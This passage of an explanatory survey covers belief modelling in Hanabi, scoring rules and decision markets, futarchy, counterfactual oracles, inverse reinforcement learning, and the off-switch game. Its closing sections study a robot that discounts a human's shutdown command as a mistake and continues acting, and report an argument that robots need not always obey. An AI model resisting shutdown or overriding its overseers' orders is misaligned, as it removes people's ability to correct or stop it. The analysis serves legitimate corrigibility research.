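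They then repeat this, using each policy as the π₀ for the next level. In the theory, each new policy is a softmax with a temperature T above zero, so the next level's beliefs are defined too. Each π₀ leads to exactly one π₁, so separately trained agents should be compatible. But a new level may score below the previous one by up to T/e per move, or about 0.29 points for 80 moves at T = 0.01.

The table gives average Hanabi scores. SAD is an earlier method that trains agents only with copies of themselves. Its agents used a different network, so the comparison is rough. The human imitator is a program trained on records of people's games.

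| Method | With itself | With a separately trained agent | With the human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Because level 1 ignores what a partner's moves imply, it scores about three points lower when it plays with itself but does far better with unfamiliar partners. The higher levels regain most of those points by adding such inferences back one step at a time.

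The network always produces a guess, which can hide the original problem. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *Off-Team Learning* that the network learns from one level's games but has to interpret the next level's. The mismatch is greatest at level 1, where the network learns from random players who score almost nothing and then has to interpret games that score about 20 points. In a harder version of Hanabi with no check for impossible cards, the network produced a hand consistent with public information on only about 83 per cent of turns. Cui and colleagues also trained it on positions from the better players' games, while still interpreting moves as the weaker policy's. This raised the figure above 99.5 per cent, and the level 1 score with separately trained partners rose from 16.71 to 21.15. *A Fine-Tuning Approach to Belief State Modeling* instead adjusts the network during the game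 to suit the current position.

### Surprises as signals

Theories based on trembles treat a surprising move as a mistake, but it may be deliberate. In the original guessing game, player 1 can have £2 for certain by choosing Out. Right never pays more than £1, so a player who gives up the £2 on purpose must be hoping for the £3 from Left. Player 2 should therefore guess Left, as in the proper equilibrium. With the altered payoffs, only Right can beat £2, so player 2 should guess Right if the move was deliberate. If it was a mistake, the theory of costly mistakes gives Left and Right probability 1/2 each.

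Hu, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination*, build a planning method on the second interpretation. In their example, Alice stands on a balcony and can see whether Bob's lever will release a trampoline or a tiger. Bob can't see this, but he can see whether she jumps. The blueprint is for both to do nothing. If Alice jumps anyway, Bob should infer that the lever releases a trampoline, because jumping would make no sense if it released a tiger. He should then pull the lever.

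Their algorithm looks for moves that the blueprint would never make with any hand. From these, it picks the move and reply that together would help the team most on average. Both players can do this calculation separately, so Bob knows what the move means when he sees it. The zero probabilities are useful here because if the blueprint sometimes made the same move at random, Bob couldn't be sure that it was a signal. In Hanabi, the algorithm was the first to produce the "finesse", an expert play in which an apparently disastrous hint prompts another player to act before the hint does any harm. However, the method assumes that Alice doesn't make the move by mistake. If she does and there is a tiger, Bob comes to harm.

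Some recent programs can form conventions with a new partner during play. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write game-playing policies as code and improve them by testing them with copies of themselves. In one version of Yokai, another cooperative card game, policies by GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.3 points with independently written partners, compared with 2.8 for level 4 of off-belief learning. In Hanabi, the written policies alone scored below the strongest earlier methods, whether paired with themselves or with one another. In principle, a Hanabi program could also handle surprises with a lexicographic belief, interpreting hints by the partner's convention and falling back on their literal content if a move contradicts that convention.

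## Can a predictor be held to its forecasts about options that are never chosen?

A forecast about an option can be tested only if someone chooses that option. A decision maker who always picks the option with the best forecast never tests the other forecasts, so an expert can sometimes gain by lying about them. The standard remedy is to give every option a positive probability of being chosen and to pay more for forecasts about the unlikely ones. Other schemes allow a deterministic choice, but most of them reward honesty only about the option chosen.

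### Why accurate experts may lie

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. It is proper if experts expect to do best by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if they expect every other report to do worse. Squared error is strictly proper. If an event has probability p and an expert reports r, the expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The last term is zero only if r = p, so the expert does best by reporting honestly. The term p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the event is, and the expert normally can't change it.

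Conditional forecasts, which have the form "if we choose A, success has probability p", can let the expert change that term. Suppose a company will hire whichever of two contractors, A and B, has the higher forecast. The true chances of success are 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Company hires | Expert's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | A | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
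| 0.05 | 0.1 | B | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |

The expert does better by understating A's chances, because B's failure is easier to predict than A's success. The company never hires A, so it never discovers the lie, just as the bets about the ten-dollar bill never settle in Garrabrant's example.

In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee an honest forecast for the best option. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, as squared error does. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) extends another of their results. If the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, a proper rule can use the forecasts for the other actions only to determine which action looks best, so it can never strictly reward accuracy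 about the others.

### Decision markets

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the outcome of each option and the decision maker then picks the option with the best forecast. Trades on the options not chosen are void. Traders earn money by improving on the previous forecast, which gives them another reason to lie.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy. The market forecast is a 2/3 chance of a profit for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. The last trader believes the chance for solar is only 1/3 and agrees with the market about wind. If the trader is honest, the company picks wind and the trader earns nothing, because the trader improved only the forecast for solar. If the trader also claims that wind can't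 make a profit, the company picks solar, the worse investment, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

The same group had published a remedy in 2011, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. The decision maker picks each option a with some probability d(a) > 0, then divides the score for the chosen option by d(a). Let s(a) be the score that a trader expects for the forecast about a if the decision maker chooses a:

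1. Expected payment = Σ d(a) × [1/d(a)] × s(a)
2. Expected payment = Σ s(a)

The probabilities cancel, as they do in inverse propensity weighting, so the trader can't gain by making one option more likely. Each s(a) is highest when the forecast for a is honest. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If every question has some chance of being marked, and the assistant divides the marked question's score by that chance, a student's expected total is the same as if the assistant had marked them all.

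The division fails if some d(a) is zero, and no other payment formula can replace it. Suppose two traders disagree only about an option that the decision maker will certainly not choose. Any report then has the same expected payment for both traders, so the same report is best for both, even though it can't match both of their beliefs. Chen and colleagues conclude that a decision market can strictly reward honesty about every option if and only if every option always has positive probability.

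As an exception, a decision maker with a single expert may rule out an option after certain forecasts. But Chen and colleagues prove that arbitrarily close to any such forecast there is another after which every option must have a positive probability of being chosen.

### How large the payments become

Suppose the company hires the contractor with the better forecast with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01. It pays the expert a fixed fee minus a deduction, which is the squared error of the forecast for the hired contractor divided by the probability of hiring that contractor. If the expert is honest, the deductions are as follows.

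| Company hires | Probability | Deduction if the contractor succeeds | Deduction if the contractor fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.01 | 81 | 1 |

An honest expert's expected deduction is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. Reporting 0.05 for A would add 0.55², or about 0.30, whichever contractor the company then favoured, so the expert no longer gains by lying. But one time in a thousand, the company hires B and B succeeds, and an honest expert loses 81 points, or £8,100 if each point is worth £100. The incentive to be honest depends on the expert being able to pay this and caring only about the average loss.

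A market operator bears a similar risk. Chen and colleagues prove that the operator's worst-case loss has no upper limit if any option's probability can get arbitrarily close to zero. A fixed budget therefore sets a minimum probability for each option, equal to the largest payment it could require (before dividing by the option's probability) divided by the budget. If that payment is £100 for each of ten options and the budget is £10,000, each option needs a probability of at least 0.01, so the best option can have at most 0.91. With more than a hundred such options, the minimum probabilities add up to more than 1, so no decision rule can meet the budget.

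*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that if the probability of choosing each option depends on the final forecasts, only the last trader knows what it will be. Everyone else trades without knowing how much the market will multiply their gains or losses. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that moves the operator's risk to a third party, who must still be able to cover the largest payments.

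The decision maker must also be willing to follow through when the random draw picks a bad option. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to risk hiring the slower developer, and call this "simply not credible behavior". The exact probabilities matter less than the commitment to follow through, since traders need only believe that every option has a chance of being chosen and that the payments will reflect that chance. If they expect the manager to draw again after a bad result, the incentive disappears.

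*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes paying for forecasts of something the decision maker will observe for every option, so that the choice need not be random. For example, a firm might ask experts to predict how each of two products will do in a consumer test, then launch the one with the better forecast. It can check both forecasts whichever product it launches. The method assumes that the test predicts sales well, and the firm can never verify this for the product it drops.

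All these schemes also assume that the experts have no other interest in the decision. An expert whose brother works for contractor B may lie even if the scoring rule is perfect. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) designs payments for experts with such interests, but in its model the decision doesn't affect the event they forecast.

### Paying for a good recommendation

A decision maker who only wants to know the best option can give the expert a share of the result. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out every way of doing this for a decision maker who maximises expected utility and always follows the recommendation.

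In the simplest example, the expert recommends an option and reports its expected utility m. The expert then pays m²/2 for m shares in the project, each of which pays out the utility the project achieves. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the expert believes that A would succeed with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1. An expert who recommends A and reports 0.6 pays 0.18 for shares worth 0.36 on average, for an expected profit of 0.18. The best possible expected profit from recommending B is only 0.005. Each additional fraction of a share costs more than the last, so the expert stops buying when the price reaches the expected value of a share, and the number of shares bought equals that value.

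The company can always hire A, but it learns nothing reliable about B. Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that, apart from special cases, such a scheme can't strictly reward honesty about anything except the best option and its expected utility. If it also rewarded accuracy about the range of possible outcomes, the expert would have a reason to recommend an option with predictable results. For example, a project that is sure to fail is easier to forecast than a good project with ten equally likely outcomes.

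This limit also applies to several experts if any of them could hold any belief about the options. The decision maker can't let experts bet against the project by short-selling shares, because none of them can be allowed to profit from its failure. The decision maker also can't pay experts according to how much they change the decision maker's mind, as a prediction market does. An expert whose information turns out to be worthless may earn as much as one whose information changes the decision.

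The decision maker must be able to measure the utility of whatever happens. Hudson (2024) objects in *Joint Scoring Rules* that this is often difficult, and that the outcome might change the decision maker's values or ability to report them honestly.

### Making two predictors compete

Hudson instead proposes asking at least two predictors for conditional forecasts and paying each one its own score minus the average score of the others, so that the payments add up to zero. The decision maker believes the most favourable forecast for each option, then picks the option that looks best.

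Suppose two predictors know the true chances for the contractors.

- If both are honest, the company hires A and each expects a payment of zero. An easier event would improve both scores equally, so neither gains by steering the company towards B.
- If both report 0.05 for A, the company hires B and each again gets zero. But either could switch to 0.6 for A. The company would then hire A, and the honest predictor would gain 0.55², or about 0.30, at the other's expense.
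- If both report 0.9 for B, the company hires B. Either could switch to 0.1 without changing the decision, because the company believes the more favourable forecast, and would gain 0.8² = 0.64.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker picks the truly best option and gets honest forecasts for it. Symmetric scoring rules can achieve this only if they are zero-sum.

The guarantee for the other options is weaker. A predictor can punish a false forecast about B only by persuading the company to hire B, which requires a forecast above 0.6. Since B's true chance is 0.1, that forecast would be off by more than 0.5. Any forecast below 0.6 would be off by less, so it could go unpunished. If B's true chance were 0.55, a rival could profit from any forecast below 0.5 by reporting slightly more than 0.6.

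A decision maker who wants honest forecasts for more options can choose at random among those that seem acceptable. Unlike in a decision market, catastrophic options can keep a probability of zero. Hudson also describes a deterministic rule that makes honesty strictly best for every option. Under this rule, the decision maker picks an option on which the predictors disagree whenever there is one. Knowing this is enough to make the predictors agree, so the decision maker ends up with the best option. But if their forecasts differ even slightly by accident, the rule picks an option on which they differ, however bad it is.

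The main assumption is that all predictors know the same true probabilities. Hudson dropped this assumption in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, using two slightly different forecasts from one neural network. Training an ordinary predictor to maximise its score made it more accurate about the chosen action but eventually less accurate about the actions as a whole, and the decision maker's utility stopped rising. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and utility kept improving. But the simulated decision maker used a softmax, so every action had positive probability. The results were similar when it ruled out the worse half of the actions, but neither version tested a fully deterministic choice.

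### The futarchy dispute

Futarchy is Hanson's proposal to govern by decision markets. His standard example, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, is a market on how a company's share price would change if it fired its chief executive. Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (June 2025) that prices in such markets reflect P(outcome | decision), but a decision maker needs P(outcome | do(decision)).

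If a decision reveals hidden information, a forecast conditional on that decision differs from a forecast of what the decision would cause. Suppose traders think Tesla would do slightly better without Elon Musk, but also suspect that the chair of its board hates him. If she fired him, they would infer that their suspicion was right and that she might go on to damage the company. The share price conditional on firing him could therefore be low even if firing him would help.

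Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem. In one example, traders buy contracts on two coins, and only the coin with the higher price is flipped. A contract on that coin pays $1 if it lands heads, and contracts on the other coin are refunded. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads and a 41 per cent chance of always landing tails. If a trader expects others to find out which kind of coin B is before the market closes, a contract on B is worth buying at any price below $1. It pays $1 if B always lands heads, and otherwise A is flipped and the trader gets a refund. The trader will therefore pay more for B than for A, even though B seems less likely to land heads.

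The post also proves that no payout formula can fix this if the market cancels bets whenever the price is too low. Two traders who agree about everything that happens when the bets stand, and disagree only about what would happen otherwise, would bid the same amount. Chen and colleagues used a similar argument to show that every option needs positive probability.

A commenter replied that the argument fails for bids that decide the outcome. Suppose a coin seems to have a 40 per cent chance of heads, and the market will flip it only if the price goes above 50 cents. It can be worth paying 45 cents for a contract on heads, because the flip will happen only if other traders learn something good about the coin. But a trader whose own bid pushes the price above 50 cents causes the flip without that good news, and gets a contract worth 40 cents. On this view, the prices of options that are unlikely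 to win are unreliable, but the market may still pick the best option, as it does in the two-coin example. If the traders find out about B, the market flips B only when it is sure to land heads, so the overall chance of heads is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6, or about 84 per cent.

Hanson replied that trades and decisions should use the same kind of conditional probability, whichever kind that is. When Dynomight asked whether he was claiming that prices generally converge to the causal probability, he didn't say that they do. His post *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* adds that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem. If the board had decided whether to fire Musk by coin toss, the decision would reveal nothing about the chair's motives, so the price would reflect the effect of firing him. This works only if the board really might decide by coin toss.

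*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that decision markets in effect follow evidential decision theory. It traces this point to Caspar Oesterheld in 2017 and to a toy example by the blogger Anders_H in 2015. Dynomight still favours using these markets but would treat their prices like observational statistics.

### Counterfactual oracles

A forecast can also change the event it describes. Suppose the true chance of a fuel shortage is 0.2, but any published forecast above 0.5 would cause panic buying and raise the chance to 0.99. A predictor scored by squared error has an expected loss of 0.16 if it reports 0.2, but only about 0.01 if it reports 0.99.

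In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a counterfactual oracle to remove this incentive. An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions. With a small probability ε, a random event hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic process later scores it against what happened. If people do read the answer, the oracle gets a fixed reward of zero. Its expected reward for an answer r is therefore

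ε × E[score of r | nobody reads r] + (1 − ε) × 0

The oracle's answer can influence the world only if someone reads it, and in that case it has no effect on the reward. The oracle does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer, so it reports 0.2. If ε, the probability that an answer is scored instead of read, were zero, every answer would earn the same reward and the oracle would have no reason to be accurate. If ε is one in a thousand, the operators must ask roughly a thousand questions for each answer they can score.

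The design assumes that the event is truly random and that a hidden answer stays hidden until after the outcome. The oracle forecasts the shortage only for the case where nobody reads its answer, not for the case where the government reads it and releases its fuel reserves. That requires a forecast conditional on releasing the reserves, which nobody can test unless the government sometimes releases them.

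## What do deterministic choices reveal about an agent's goals?

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain an agent's behavior. A deterministic agent's choices show which option it prefers, but not by how much, or how it ranks the options it rejects. To estimate these, most methods assume that the agent makes random mistakes, so the preference strengths they report depend on that assumption.

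Economists have long studied the same problem as dynamic discrete choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of workers choosing between job offers and doctors choosing treatments. In both cases, the data contain situations and choices but no rewards.

### How frequencies become values

Suppose an observer watches the van but doesn't know how much its program values each route. The observer needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how an agent's rewards lead to its choices. If the program is Boltzmann-rational with temperature τ, the definition of softmax gives

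V(bridge) − V(tunnel) = τ × log( P(bridge) / P(tunnel) )

If the program takes the bridge on 73 per cent of mornings and the tunnel on 27 per cent, and τ is 1, the gap in value is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

If the program always takes the bridge, the formula gives log(1/0), which is infinite, so no finite gap fits the data best. A gap of 5 gives 100 bridge mornings in a row a probability of 0.51, a gap of 10 gives them 0.995, and any larger gap gives them a higher probability still. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove the same for a robot that learns from a human's orders. After one order there is no maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward, because scaling the reward up always makes the order more probable. They suggest capping the size of the reward, but for the van the cap would determine the estimated gap.

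The observer could instead assume that the program never makes mistakes. The logged choices then have probability one under every reward function that favours the bridge and probability zero under every one that favours the tunnel. The observer therefore learns which route has the higher reward, but not how much higher it is.

This model also fails after a single mistake. Suppose a faulty sensor sends the van through the tunnel on one morning in 100. Every reward function that prefers either route then has a likelihood of zero. If the observer hasn't allowed for an exact tie, Bayes' rule gives 0/0. Otherwise, the tie is the only hypothesis left, and the observer concludes that a program which took the bridge 99 times doesn't care which route it takes. The Boltzmann model would estimate a reward gap of log(99), or about 4.6.

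### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first formalized the problem of inferring an agent's rewards from its behavior in 2000. They assumed that the agent's policy is optimal and that rewards depend only on the state. Even then, a reward of zero everywhere is always a solution, because it makes every policy optimal, and there are many other degenerate solutions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that if an agent always takes the same action in a given state, an observer can explain this by giving that action any positive reward and every other action zero.

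Some of the ambiguity remains even if the agent's choices are random. Potential shaping changes a reward function without changing which policies are optimal. It uses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and a discount factor γ, the number below 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. The new reward for going from state s to state s′ is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

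Along any route, the Φ(s′) added at one step cancels the Φ(s) subtracted at the next, so the discounted total changes only by −Φ(starting state), which the agent can't affect.

For example, suppose the van drives from the depot to a halfway point and then to the shop, with γ = 0.9. Let Φ be 10 at the halfway point and 0 elsewhere.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to halfway point | 0 | 9 |
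| Halfway point to shop | 10 | 0 |
| Halfway point back to depot | 0 | −10 |

Driving to the shop is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original reward and 9 + 0 = 9 under the shaped one. Turning back halfway is worth 0 under both. An observer can't tell from the van's behaviour whether its program gets the reward for reaching the shop or for getting halfway and not turning back.

Cao and colleagues work out how much ambiguity remains for an entropy-regularised expert. Such an agent maximises its reward plus λ times its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, and this leads to a softmax policy. If the observed policy π gives every action positive probability, the rewards that could have produced it are exactly those of the form

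f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here T gives the probability of each next state, and the observer may choose any function v from states to numbers. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward function has 40 unknown numbers and the policy supplies 30 independent ones, so 10 remain undetermined, one for each state.

A deterministic policy doesn't reveal how much better its chosen option is. Suppose the tunnel is worse than the other route by 1. The program takes the tunnel on 27 per cent of mornings at λ = 1, about once in 22,000 mornings at λ = 0.1, and about once in 10⁴³ at λ = 0.01. As λ falls towards 0, the first term, λ log π(tunnel), approaches −1, so a long enough record of choices would still reveal the gap. At λ = 0 the policy is deterministic and the term becomes 0 × log 0, which doesn't determine the gap.

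### What each kind of behaviour determines

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the standard behavioural models. They prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and changes that move reward between an action's possible results while keeping the action's average reward the same. For example, a program that gets a reward of 1 for arriving on time over a bridge that is reliable 60 per cent of the time behaves the same as one that gets 0.6 for using the bridge. Neither kind of change affects how the reward function ranks policies in that environment, so the observer can recover the whole ranking.

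Optimal behaviour reveals much less. Suppose a ferry also serves the shop, and the program values the bridge at 3, the tunnel at 2 and the ferry at 0. A Boltzmann-rational program with a temperature of 1 takes the bridge on 70.5 per cent of mornings, the tunnel on 26 per cent and the ferry on 3.5 per cent, so the observer learns that the tunnel is its second choice. An optimal program always takes the bridge, and would do the same if the tunnel were worth 0 and the ferry 2, so the observer couldn't predict which it would take if the bridge closed. Skalse and Abate prove that optimal behaviour does not generally determine the ranking of policies, except in an environment with one state and two actions.

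| Observed behaviour | What it determines in the same environment |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, with a known temperature | The ranking of all policies |
| Optimal, taking every equally good action sometimes | Which policies are optimal |
| Optimal, with some equally good actions never taken | At least one optimal policy, but not always the full set |

The last row applies to a deterministic agent that breaks ties. If the bridge and the tunnel are equally good and the program always picks the bridge, the log is the same as it would be if the tunnel were worse.

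*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses a related limit on what one action can reveal about a perfectly rational human's goal. In the van example, suppose the observer initially thinks the program is equally likely to prefer the bridge or to be indifferent between the routes. If an indifferent program picks at random, seeing the van take the bridge one morning raises the probability of a preference to 2/3. Seeing it take the bridge on more mornings would raise the probability further if an indifferent program made a new random choice each day. If it instead breaks ties by a fixed rule that is equally likely to favour either route, the probability stays at 2/3 however long the observer watches.

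### The precision comes from the noise

The Boltzmann model can recover the size of a preference because it assumes that an agent makes large mistakes less often than small ones, at a known rate. If a program takes the bridge on 73 per cent of mornings, the utility gap between its options is 1 at a temperature of 1 and 10 at a temperature of 10, so the frequencies alone cannot determine the gap.

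Economists usually express this assumption by including in each option's value a random shock that the agent sees and the observer doesn't. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a long right tail, the choices follow a softmax. Kang shows that with suitable units this model and entropy regularisation produce identical data, so nobody can tell from a log whether an agent chooses randomly or responds to hidden shocks. A gap of 1 is therefore measured relative to the assumed size of the shocks.

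The shape of the noise matters most when behaviour is nearly deterministic. The table compares the softmax model with a model where the difference between the two shocks is normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

| Share of mornings on the bridge | Gap under softmax | Gap under normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| 99.9999% | 13.8 | 8.6 |

If the program uses epsilon-exploration, it takes the worse route equally often however bad that route is, so the frequencies contain no information about the size of the gap. With ε = 0.1, an observer who assumes a softmax with a temperature of 1 would always estimate a gap of 2.9.

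Skalse and Abate work out exactly which mistakes the standard models can tolerate. If the observer assumes Boltzmann-rationality, the inferred reward function still has the right optimal policies as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. An epsilon-exploring agent meets this condition. Skalse and Abate add that most sensible algorithms would treat an action with probability zero as very rare, so the requirement that the agent sometimes take every action may not matter much in practice. The observer recovers the ranking of all policies only if the agent really is Boltzmann-rational, although the assumed temperature may be wrong. A model that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no misspecification, even if the observer only wants to know which policies are optimal.

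Under all the standard models, the inferred reward function can also be far from the true one if the observer is even slightly wrong about the agent's discount factor or the effects of its actions. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that small errors usually have this effect.

### Keeping every feasible reward

An observer can keep every reward function that fits the agent's behavior instead of choosing one. Ng and Russell's condition for an optimal policy is a set of linear inequalities, each requiring that following the policy be worth at least as much as first taking some other action and then following the policy. The feasible reward functions are those that satisfy all the inequalities. For the van that always takes the bridge, these are all the reward functions under which the bridge is at least as good as the tunnel.

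This requires no assumption about noise, but it often leaves practical questions open. For example, the set supports copying the program but doesn't show whether the bridge would be worth a £2 toll. To get a single answer, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that make the observed policy look much better than its alternatives, a preference that comes from the analyst, not the data.

Members of the set may also imply different choices in a new environment. Suppose the bridge's reliability falls from 0.6 to 0.4 while the tunnel's stays at 0.5. A program rewarded for punctuality would switch to the tunnel, while one that earns 0.6 for using the bridge would not. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem also affects Boltzmann-rational agents, whose behaviour in one environment is never enough to guarantee the right optimal policies once the effects of actions change.

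Economists often resolve the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one action, called the anchor action, in every state. In a well-known study of bus maintenance, the anchor action was replacing the engine, because the analyst knew the price of a new one. Kang shows that the anchor action's rewards determine all the others. The proof takes the logarithm of the anchor action's probability, so the method still fails if the agent never takes that action.

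### Watching the agent in several environments

Changing the environment can also distinguish rewards that look alike. In the example of the van with a halfway point, suppose the program can cancel the trip for a reward of 7. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trip is worth 9 under both the original and the shaped reward, so the program drives either way. A second program with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5 would cancel under the original reward, where the trip is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, and drive under the shaped one, where the trip is still worth 9.

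Cao and colleagues study two entropy-regularised agents that share a reward function but have different discount factors or environments. They prove that if the differences are varied enough, the two policies together determine the reward function up to an added constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a test for this in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The analyst builds a matrix from the discount factors and the transition probabilities of both environments. The policies determine the reward function up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank, the number of independent columns, is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

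The method fails if the state includes something that develops independently of everything else, such as the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward function then can't be identified from any number of experts. For example, a bonus on every sunny day wouldn't change the program's behavior, because the program can't affect the weather.

These theorems assume softmax policies, which give every action positive probability. A deterministic agent provides less information in each environment, but an experimenter who can choose the environments can make up for this. Suppose the experimenter charges the van a toll on the bridge and raises it until the program switches to the tunnel. If money counts in the program's reward and it switches at £3, the bridge is worth £3 more to it than the tunnel. Each toll shows only whether the gap is larger or smaller, but ten well-chosen tolls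 can narrow a range of £10 to about a penny. Cao and colleagues cite work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that uses chosen environments in this way and, without assuming any noise, identifies rewards that depend only on the state, up to a constant and a change of scale.

The toll varies the agent's circumstances, which substitutes for randomness in its actions. This requires an experiment, because a log from one unchanging environment contains no such variation. It also assumes that the agent detects the toll and responds to it.

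### Recovering what the agent believes

An agent's choices can also reveal its picture of the world if its goals are known. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Their proof recovers the model from the agent's choices by mixing different changes to the environment in varying proportions and finding the point at which the agent's best decision switches. For optimal agents, this identifies the causal graph and the probabilities of the variables that affect the agent's utility, apart from rare special cases. The proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect those variables and that no single decision is always best.

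*General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens et al., 2025) varies the goals instead of the environment. Suppose someone can give the van's program any goal and lets it choose between two: being on time on at most k of the next ten tunnel trips, or on more than k. If the tunnel is reliable 80 per cent of the time, the chance of at most seven punctual trips is 0.32 and the chance of at most eight is 0.62. A program that picks the more achievable goal therefore switches to the first goal at k = 8, which shows that the program's estimate is about eight punctual trips in ten.

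Richens and colleagues prove that for agents that are good enough at such goals, the error in the recovered probabilities shrinks as the goals get longer, even if the agent is completely deterministic. An agent that can pursue only immediate goals need not have a world model, so there may be nothing for the method to recover. Both results also require the agent's responses to many hypothetical environments or goals, which is far more than a record of its ordinary behaviour.

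### A robot that discounts the order to stop

A robot that infers goals can be dangerous if its hypotheses exclude the truth. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is unsure of U, the value of an action to a human. The human knows U, and being off is worth 0. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

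If the human never makes mistakes, they press the switch exactly when U is negative. Waiting is then worth the average of max(U, 0), which is at least as much as the robot could get by acting or switching itself off. For example, if the robot thinks U is equally likely to be 2 or −10, acting is worth −4, switching itself off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot strictly prefers to wait if its prior gives positive probability to both positive and negative values of U.

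Now suppose the robot's prior gives probability 1/2 each to U = 1 and U = 2, but the true value is −10, perhaps because the designer forgot about a kind of damage. The robot waits, and the human presses the switch.

If the robot assumes humans never make mistakes, pressing has probability zero under both hypotheses. Bayes' rule then gives 0/0, and the robot's next action depends on how its programmers handled that error.

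If the robot instead assumes that the human is Boltzmann-rational with a temperature of 1, it gives a mistaken press the positive probability 1/(1 + e^U), so the update is defined.

| U | Prior | Chance that the human presses | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.307 |

The robot's expected utility from acting falls from 1.5 to 0.693 × 1 + 0.307 × 2, or about 1.31. This is still more than 0, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and carries on if it can. More presses won't change this, because its estimate can never fall below 1. This robot wouldn't have waited in the first place, because it assumes the human makes mistakes and so values waiting at about 1.25 and acting at 1.5.

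Noise in the model of the human therefore makes the update well defined, but the probability of −10 stays at zero unless the prior gives it a positive value. If the prior gives −10 a probability of 1 per cent and splits the rest equally, one press lowers the expected utility to 0.75 and a second lowers it to −0.95, so the robot stops. If the prior gives −10 a probability of one in a million, the human would have to press nine times.

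The numbers also depend on the softmax assumption. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this assumption typically unrealistic, and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes. But if every value in the prior is positive, the robot's expected utility from acting can't be negative, whatever mistakes the human makes.

### Should the robot obey anyway?

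Milli and colleagues argue that robots should not always obey. In their example, a self-driving car should give up control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches to manual driving by accident. They prove that if a human sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model is correct, a robot that infers the human's preferences does better than one that follows every order. Always obeying is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

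Milli and colleagues also show how this depends on the robot's model of the human's reward. A robot that acts on its best estimate of the reward follows an order only if the order is the best action under some reward it considers possible. For example, if a robot assumes that the human's reward rises or falls in proportion to speed, it may accept an order to go as fast or as slowly as possible, but never an order to go at medium speed. They find that leaving out features the human cares about makes a robot less obedient than it should be, while adding irrelevant features makes it more obedient. They therefore recommend giving robots models that are too complex rather than too simple.

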